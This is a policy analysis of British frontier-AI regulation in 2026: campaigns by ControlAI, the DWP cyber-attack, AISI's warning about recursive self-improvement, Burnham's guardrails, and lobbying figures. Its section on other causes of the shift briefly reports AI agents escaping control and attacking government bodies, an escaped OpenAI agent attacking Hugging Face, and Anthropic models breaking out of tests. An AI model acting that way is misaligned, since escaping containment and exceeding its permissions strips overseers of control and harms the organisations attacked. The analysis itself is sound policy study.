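Narayan promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Lord Leong had told the Lords almost the same thing in February, under Starmer. Neither minister said what would make a law necessary or who would decide. Narayan added that the government would not "look to law alone" but would also rely on British science and technical skill to understand AI systems and defend against them.

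He was more specific about harms people already suffer. As well as the ban on AI-made intimate images, he took credit for announcing a ban on social media for under-16s. Both bans show ministers are willing to restrict technology companies when they think the public wants it. But the measures deal with how people use a product, and place no duty on a company training a frontier model.

On frontier AI itself, he focused on international work. Developers increasingly publish capable models for anyone to download, which he said made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". He said AISI would help shape international technical standards and would publish its first view of the priorities that afternoon. This was concrete work, but standards bind companies only if a law or contract requires them to comply.

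### The cyber-attack and AISI's warning

The government's tone changed sharply at the end of November. On Friday 27 November somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took services offline as a precaution. According to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), payments continued and the government had no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, but people could not make new claims or update existing ones online.

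Burnham told the committee on the Monday that the attackers had used AI tools. He based this on the speed and nature of the attack, while investigators were still trying to establish the cause. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber-attacks, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Organisations may have become better at recognising such attacks or more willing to report them, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise in one month.

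The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham the day before he appeared, and he asked it to publish the letter. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Self quotes their central judgement, which they called highly uncertain, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already happening.

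They feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, and those systems then do the same. Their warning came from inside the government, but it concerned much the same kind of work that ControlAI's draft bill would criminalise.

### Four guardrails

Burnham answered the letter with four principles for an international agreement. He called them "guardrails", which he said was President Trump's phrase. Byrne, who questioned him, published the transcript.

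**Human control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is by far the most demanding of the four principles if governments take it literally. AISI knows of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, so a country that insisted on such evidence would have to stop its companies from building those systems. A country could also read the principle loosely, sign it and change nothing.

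Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. The business committee had called for compulsory incident reporting twelve days earlier. British ministers could propose this requirement in a domestic bill at any time, at least for companies operating in the UK.

**Independent checks.** Outside experts should be able to see whether developers are managing the risks, and Burnham suggested they might work inside the laboratories. That would be a much stronger check than the present arrangement, in which a company decides what to show AISI. Inspectors based in a laboratory could see how staff use a model before its release, which matters a great deal if the main worry is AI that builds AI.

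Under "AI for good", developers should concentrate on useful purposes such as science and medicine, and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. This seems hard to reconcile with letting anyone download a powerful model, as a growing number of developers do. Governments that want cheap, open models for their own industries may therefore resist the principle.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to accept these principles in what he calls the Manchester Compact, after the city where Britain will host their summit in November 2027. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the meeting in Miami where the United States hands over the G20 presidency. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries.

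For the time being, he relied on persuasion, and no law required companies to cooperate. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before the session, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them independent evaluations by AISI.

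### Money, a committee and another review

Burnham could do some of what he announced on his own authority as prime minister, and he has set up an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A cabinet committee brings together ministers with an interest in a subject, and its decisions bind the whole government. It could settle a dispute between, for example, a business department that wants investment and a home secretary who wants inspection powers. No minister had clearly been in charge of the promised bill since July, but campaigners now know which committee would have to approve it.

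The government also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how the money would be divided, and most of it could go on defending public services without improving anyone's knowledge of frontier models. Money for testing would let AISI examine models more thoroughly, provided the companies kept handing them over.

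The DWP attack exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose new rules would cover power companies and data centres but not necessarily the government's own services. Ministers promised an amendment that would commit them only to reviewing whether to include those services. Burnham separately ordered an investigation into the attack and a rapid review of every department's defences. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

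These measures would make Britain harder to attack. Timandra Harkness had recommended something similar in answer to Sobel's bill, and they are worth taking whatever Parliament decides about frontier developers. But they leave the burden on the people who might be attacked. Narayan went further in this direction on 2 December, advising the public to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", as Barker reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

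### What Burnham said about a domestic law

The committee asked Burnham whether the government would introduce an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree common principles before legislating nationally, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He said the cyber bill let ministers add further requirements, but accepted that it did not fully address AI's wider problems. He also acknowledged that AI might move so fast that governments would have to start introducing safeguards before the Manchester summit. The government set no timetable for a bill.

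Starmer's ministers had usually argued that existing regulators could handle most AI, which implied that a new law was largely unnecessary. Burnham instead accepted that there was a gap and argued about the order in which to fill it.

The government had not dropped its older argument, however. On 20 November, six days after the deadline, it replied to the human rights committee's call for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Business Quarter reported that the government stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators. Ministers can hold both positions without contradiction, because a broad law on the use of AI is a separate question from a narrow law on frontier developers. But after 30 November it was harder for them to point to existing regulators when asked about frontier models.

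### The case for an international agreement first

The best argument for Burnham's plan to seek an international agreement before legislating is that a British act would have limited reach over American and Chinese companies. An agreement that included Washington and Beijing would deal with the danger at its source, and Britain has an unusually good chance of getting one. It holds the G20 presidency for a single year, it has a testing institute that other governments want to learn from, and, as Burnham told the United Nations, it is America's closest ally and also works with the European Union, China, India and Brazil. Legislating alone could waste that chance. Trump might treat a British law on a handful of mostly American companies as an attack on them, and the companies could stop giving AISI the early access its expertise depends on. It is also unclear what the law should require. If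 nobody can yet show that safety techniques will work on stronger models, Parliament could easily write the wrong tests into an act and find them out of date within a year. If countries agreed on standards first, a later British law could enforce them, and companies would have one set of rules to follow instead of twenty.

This argument is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against modest duties. Parliament could require any company that offers a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it first and to report serious incidents. It could leave the technical details to regulations that ministers update, much as the Tony Blair Institute proposed. Britain could do this without other governments' agreement, and would already have these rules when it asked them to adopt the same ones.

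The bigger problem is timing. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit before legislating, a frontier law could hardly take effect before 2028, four years after Labour promised it. De Zoete and Burnikell had just warned that governments might get no clear notice of an acceleration. Barker thought Burnham's first four months in office suggested that his timetable could shift dramatically. Parliament can pass an urgent bill in days, but only if somebody has already worked out what should be in it, and the lapsed work on testing was the obvious place to start.

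### Each demand and its outcome

The table gives the position in the first days of December 2026. "Unanswered" includes demands that ministers acknowledged without accepting or refusing them.

| Demand | Who made it | Outcome | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the promised frontier bill | Signatories of the ControlAI statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others | Unanswered | Kept the option open, put international principles first and gave no date |
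| Consult on the bill or publish a timetable | Sarah Olney, Anneliese Dodds, Lord Holmes | Unanswered | Published neither |
| Make testing before release compulsory | Dodds, Lord Tarassenko | Unanswered | Worked on it under Starmer, then let it lapse; testing is still voluntary |
| Put AISI on a statutory footing | Olney, the LabourList writer and others | Unanswered | Gave more money for testing frontier AI, but no legal powers over developers |
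| License advanced AI development | Speakers at the September conference in Parliament | Unanswered | Proposed no licensing law |
| Take emergency powers to shut down AI systems | Sponsors of the shutdown amendment | Partly met | Said the cyber bill already lets them order an organisation to stop using a model; accepted no duty on data centres to prepare for a shutdown |
| Ban superintelligence in the UK | Alex Sobel and the September letter | Refused | Called a ban the wrong approach |
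| Seek an international agreement on superintelligence | The September letter, Lord Hunt | Partly met | Planned a G20 compact on human control of AI, without proposing a ban |
| Acknowledge publicly how grave the risk is | Lord Fairfax, Baroness Berger | Partly met | Burnham warned that AI could improve itself in ways people might not control |
| Pass a wide AI law with a single regulator | The human rights committee | Refused in effect | Replied that specialist regulators should continue in their role |
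| Require incident reports and independent checks of developers | The business committee | Unanswered | Included both in the international principles; a formal reply to the committee is due by 18 January 2027 |

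## How far the campaigns moved ministers

The campaigns clearly changed what Parliament discussed but had much less effect on what ministers did. The government began to change its policy on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, weeks after Alex Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill and more than 70 parliamentarians wrote to Andy Burnham. Campaigners can reasonably claim some credit, but in the same months AI agents attacked government computer systems abroad, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and Britain prepared to lead the G20.

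### Timing

A campaign that influences a minister usually leaves some evidence. The minister may act soon after the campaign does, adopt its wording or proposals, cite it as a reason, or meet its organisers. Any of these signs can mislead. A minister who acts soon after receiving a letter may be responding to a cyber-attack in the same week. Similar proposals may reflect shared sources, since campaigners and officials often take their ideas from the same experts. Politicians would rather credit an official than a lobbyist, so they may not mention a campaign that influenced them. Some meetings are only a courtesy. Several signs together would make a good case for influence, especially if the decision had no other obvious cause.

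Ministers retreated from a frontier law between late 2024 and May 2026, the same period in which ControlAI collected its 125 signatures. This timing is evidence against the campaigns having moved ministers before the summer of 2026. The signatures may have discouraged ministers from openly dropping the promise, but nobody can test that.

There were so many campaign events in the autumn that almost anything ministers did would have come soon after one. Events in Parliament between 7 September and 18 November included a conference on extreme risk, Sobel's bill, the September letter, two committee reports and a hearing with former employees of AI companies. Some of the government's steps came too early to be a response to the bill or the letter. Its amendments on suppliers' products appeared in a list dated 4 September, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke to MPs about the growing independence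 of AI agents on 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech. Sobel's shutdown amendment, which MPs had debated in June, could still have influenced those steps.

### The October clause in the cyber bill

In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal better with "AI cyber and loss of control risks". They were looking, for example, at how organisations could report near misses and how others could learn from AI incidents.

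A week later ministers tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith, who opposed the clause, thought it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and penalise those that refused. On Smith's reading, a developer could come within the law because an energy company or a data centre used its model. Both descriptions may be right, since a clause can give ministers wide powers that have no effect until they write the regulations.

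The clause is the campaigners' best evidence that they influenced legislation. It resembles proposals that parliamentarians had already made for the same bill, including Lord Clement-Jones's section on AISI's inspection and enforcement powers and one to send AISI details of AI incidents within 72 hours. ITPro had reported peers' demand for emergency powers six weeks before ministers tabled the clause. The ideas could have reached the government through its contact with parliamentarians. In June Narayan had agreed to meet Sobel and encouraged him to work with ministers on the risk, and the October statement promised to consider proposals "with parliamentarians" as well as with technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out.

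Officials could have reached the same result by themselves, however. The bill already made essential services report serious cyber-attacks, so adding AI incidents was an obvious next step once agents had started causing them. Narayan's stated reason was that agents were becoming more capable and independent. Ministers also left out the most distinctive parts of the shutdown amendment, such as emergency equipment in data centres, regular exercises and reports on superintelligence. Copying any of those would have been strong evidence that the campaign had influenced them. Backbenchers probably made ministers more willing to use this bill for AI, while the incidents did more to determine what the clause covered and when it appeared.

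The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was still not law six days later, when the Prime Minister's Office promised another amendment.

### The reasons Burnham gave

Burnham's four guardrails overlap with the recent report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, especially on incident reports and independent checks, as its chair, Liam Byrne, pointed out to him. But these ideas were not new. The companies' Seoul commitments of 2024 had covered outside testing and openness about risks, and Finland was gathering support for a declaration on human control by September. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told him that the statement had come from his conversations with AI companies, from AISI and from talks with other leaders, and that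 some people in the companies had told him "intervention is needed". He did not name a campaign group, and his office's account of the day does not mention one. Byrne had asked him about the companies, though, so his answer should not be read as denying that the committee had any influence.

AISI's advice is the best documented cause of what Burnham said that day. He read its letter to the committee, and his warning about AI that improves itself closely follows the letter. The letter probably did not start the process, because it reached him on the Sunday and his office could hardly have arranged all of Monday's announcements overnight. Burnham also told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" and had been hearing for some time that the government's position needed to change. The letter may have been a public version of what AISI had already told him.

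### Who gets to meet ministers

lgonza and a co-author, whose study of ControlAI supplied many of the figures on its recruitment, also counted ministers' meetings. They used the government's published records and the register of consultant lobbyists for October 2024 to December 2025. In those fifteen months, ministers across government had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters. They had about one with ControlAI.

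The technology department, which was then responsible for the promised bill, held 314 of the industry meetings, or nearly five a week, and had none with ControlAI. Its ministers met Google and Google DeepMind 37 times, compared with 28 meetings with everyone outside the industry. The study gives an overall ratio of 8.7 industry voices to one other. That does not quite match its other figures, because 314 to 28 is about eleven to one, but the imbalance is large either way.

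The study warns against reading too much into the comparison. ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings nobody has to publish, while companies concentrated on ministers. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. The records also leave out special advisers, informal contacts and the work of companies' own lobbying staff, so the true industry figure must be higher. The table does not show that ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office. The count stops in December 2025, before the shutdown amendment and seven months before Burnham took office.

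Even so, given the figures, direct persuasion of ministers is unlikely to explain any change in policy before 2026. If ControlAI influenced ministers, it did so mainly through other parliamentarians, as it had planned.

### ControlAI compared with eight other campaigns

The same study calls ControlAI's work in Parliament one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics. Its writers disclose their close ties to ControlAI as a conflict of interest. They chose eight other campaigns that varied in method, size and political circumstances, then compared how many people each had recruited, how long it took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with.

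The campaigns counted very different things, which limits the headline comparison between ControlAI's 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months and the totals of much slower or better-funded rivals. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited 1,152 local councillors, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counted members of parliamentary groups over forty years. The Conservative Environment Network counted MPs who had joined a caucus with broad principles. Only the other four campaigns asked MPs to back a fairly specific position in public. Because ControlAI's 125 includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, the table compares only the numbers of MPs.

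| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Period | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on AI | About 47 | 16 months | 3 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Backed a referendum on the European Union | 87 | About 12 months | 7 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Backed a Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | About 5½ years | 3 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | About 3 years | 1 |
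| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3½ years | 10 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at a respectable but not exceptional rate. The People's Pledge recruited them about two and a half times as fast. Zero Hour matched ControlAI's rate with one or two parliamentary staff to ControlAI's three, but it also had tens of thousands of registered supporters putting pressure on MPs, and ControlAI's staff were also recruiting elsewhere. The table excludes peers, who deserve some weight because they can amend bills and defeat the government. With peers included, ControlAI recruited nearly six parliamentarians a month to Zero Hour's four. Long campaigns also tend to look slow on average, because the most willing MPs sign early.

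The People's Pledge had large advantages. Many MPs already wanted a referendum, a YouGov poll had found 61% of the public in favour before the campaign started, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of the launch. ControlAI was asking MPs to talk about human extinction, which hardly any politician had done. The study is right to allow for these differences, but it overlooks an advantage ControlAI had. It lists the absence of any earlier legislation or agreement in Parliament as a handicap and does not count Labour's manifesto promise as a help, although few new campaigns begin by asking a government to do what it promised voters a few months earlier.

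The study's comparisons show that fast recruitment does not necessarily change policy. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum and Britain held one in 2016, but the 81 Conservative MPs who rebelled on the issue in October 2011 might well have done so without the campaign. Results UK has far more parliamentarians signed up than the People's Pledge ever had, but has never had a success on the scale of the referendum.

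### How the Big Ask got its climate law

The Big Ask is a better guide to what ControlAI was attempting, because it called for a kind of law that no country had passed. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a coalition behind the demand, and 412 MPs, 64% of the House, signed a motion calling for a climate change bill. Eighteen months after the launch, the government included one in the Queen's Speech, and it became the Climate Change Act in November 2008.

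Signing a motion takes little effort, as lgonza and the co-author point out, and no government has to act on one. But once nearly two-thirds of MPs have signed, ministers know that a bill will pass easily and that refusing it will annoy many of their own MPs. Constituents' letters gave MPs a reason to sign. The Conservatives' new leader, David Cameron, had also called for a climate bill, so Labour risked looking less green than the opposition.

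The campaign for a frontier AI law had almost none of the Big Ask's advantages. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, about one for every 20 people who wrote in support of the Big Ask. About 7% of MPs had signed ControlAI's statement. The Conservative front bench criticised Labour for delay but did not promise a law of its own, so ministers lost nothing to the opposition by waiting. The organisations that might have formed a coalition wanted at least four different laws, while the Big Ask's supporters agreed on one.

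The two laws also differ in whom they bind. The Climate Change Act placed its main duty on ministers, who had to meet a national emissions target, and no foreign company could respond to that by withdrawing from Britain. A frontier AI law would bind a few mostly American companies whose products the government wants, so even a campaign as large as the Big Ask would have met more resistance.

### Other causes of the autumn shift

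| Possible cause | Date in 2026 | Did Burnham cite it on 30 November? | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents' escapes and attacks on government bodies | July to October | No | The October plans on AI incidents and the new clause |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September | No | Wider public interest in superintelligence |
| The G20 presidency | Burnham made AI its priority in September | Yes | The choice of an international agreement |
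| Attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | 27 November | Yes | The reviews of government cyber defences |
| Warnings from heads of AI companies | Late November | Yes | Burnham's decision to speak out |
| AISI's advice | Letter of 29 November | Yes | The warning about AI that improves itself |
| Public opinion | Throughout | No | General pressure to do something |

The DWP attack and AISI's letter came too late to explain Burnham's September promise on the G20 or the October clause. The attacks by AI agents are a much better explanation for the October measures. Breese lists incidents involving government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, reported in the weeks before Narayan's statement. The statement announced work on a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm, which a government would be expected to do after such attacks even without a campaign.

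Coxon's resignation probably helped the campaigns more than it directly influenced ministers. Breese credits it with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. ControlAI had been trying to do that for nearly two years, and a departing employee of a leading company was a more striking messenger than a campaign group. The government responded to the warnings from Anthropic's researchers in September mostly by pointing to AISI's existing work.

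Public opinion is a weak explanation for the change because it was already favourable. ControlAI's poll of January 2025 found 87% support for a safety regime, yet ministers retreated over the next year and a half. People may have cared more about the issue by late 2026. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, acknowledged public demand for clear action on AI safety, but he did so while explaining why the government would not legislate (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

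American politicians acted in the same months. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on AI safety. They cited the July attack on Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI agent and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had broken out of tests (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The timing suggests that politicians in the two countries were responding to a shared cause, most obviously these incidents. But ControlAI's campaigning could also be a shared cause, because the group works in Washington too. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices.

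Burnham's arrival in July also makes the campaigns' influence harder to judge. He moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, closer to him, and wanted a subject on which Britain could lead. A prime minister with different priorities might have passed the same letter from AISI to a junior minister. But Burnham kept Narayan as AI minister and refused to support a ban, so the change of leader altered the government's ambitions abroad more than its plans for a law at home.

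The campaigns may still have made the government respond sooner. The incidents did not settle how ministers should respond, and campaigners had been telling parliamentarians for months that AI agents might escape their developers' control. When agents did escape, some MPs and peers already had amendments and questions ready. But the incidents and AISI's advice would probably have led to something like the October clause and the November speech anyway, and the campaigns alone seem much less likely to have done so.

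### What held ministers back

Reynolds gave the clearest explanation of the government's reluctance in the BBC interview of 6 December. He rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main concern was that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Earlier that week Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become normal. Jaan Tallinn, the investor who helps fund ControlAI, said on the same programme as Reynolds that companies should pause AI training.

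Ministers have some reason to worry about access. In June the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. In the October statement, Narayan described weeks of work with the companies and the American government to keep AISI's early access to the most powerful models. As Smith points out, Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. It also needs the best models to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. In two government trials, AI helped find and fix 1,352 such weaknesses in 18 departments' code.

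The evidence that regulation would cut Britain off from AI models is weaker. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. The figure for the European Union, which has a much broader AI law than anything Labour promised, was 11%. If the law caused the whole difference, it affected four releases in a hundred. Those four could include an especially important model, and companies could more easily ignore Britain because it is a smaller market. But on these figures, modest duties seem likely to bring occasional delays rather than a general loss of access. Britain also had trouble with access in 2026, when it had no frontier law, because of decisions in Washington and at Anthropic. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

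AISI gives ministers bargaining power as well as something to lose. Companies and the American government benefit from its tests and would give up that benefit by shutting it out. AISI's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Trump's views made a British law more awkward for ministers. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Nobody has published evidence that the US government demanded that Britain drop the frontier bill. Ministers may not have needed such a demand, since the bill would mainly bind American companies and they knew the White House opposed such rules.

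Growth policy also discouraged ministers from legislating. Cavanaugh and Singer report that data centre projects face waits of up to fifteen years for a grid connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. A government trying to attract AI investment despite those problems will hesitate to add new legal duties. The British industry that checks AI systems for safety and reliability has grown up around AISI and employs more than 12,500 people. Compulsory testing might bring its firms more business, but they would suffer if AISI lost its access to the leading models.

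These motives help to explain why ministers preferred powers in a cyber bill to a law on developers. They could defend the cyber powers as protection for hospitals and power stations, and decide later how far to use them against an AI company. Reynolds said that a legal duty to test would be counterproductive, but seven weeks earlier, if Smith reads the October clause correctly, the government was seeking a power to make some developers test their models.

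### Effects on Parliament, on ministers' language and on the law

The campaigns had their clearest effect on Parliament's agenda. Campaign groups helped with three of the debates, as well as the shutdown amendment and the superintelligence bill. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Lord Holmes had been campaigning for an AI law since 2023, before ControlAI started briefing parliamentarians. But it is unlikely that the Lords would have debated a moratorium on superintelligence, or that an MP would have tried to make it a crime, without an organisation working on the subject full time.

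The effect on ministers' language is smaller and harder to separate from other causes. Burnham spoke of "recursive self-improvement", which is AISI's term, and his office's account of 30 November mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. Ministers used the campaigners' vocabulary more often when rejecting their demands. The campaigns had made the question of a ban on superintelligence hard to avoid, and at the Labour conference Narayan had to explain why Britain did not need one. According to Breese, he argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright argument overstated the law, because a developer who copies material without permission risks being sued but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

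The campaigns deserve some credit for the October clause and perhaps for the promise to review whether the cyber bill should cover government services, though the DWP attack is a much simpler explanation for that promise. They deserve no similar credit on the frontier bill. The government had more reason to pass one in December 2026 than at any time since the election, because its own experts were warning that AI might advance beyond human control. A senior minister ruled it out that week, saying that American companies might stop supplying Britain, and support from more parliamentarians would have done little to ease that fear.
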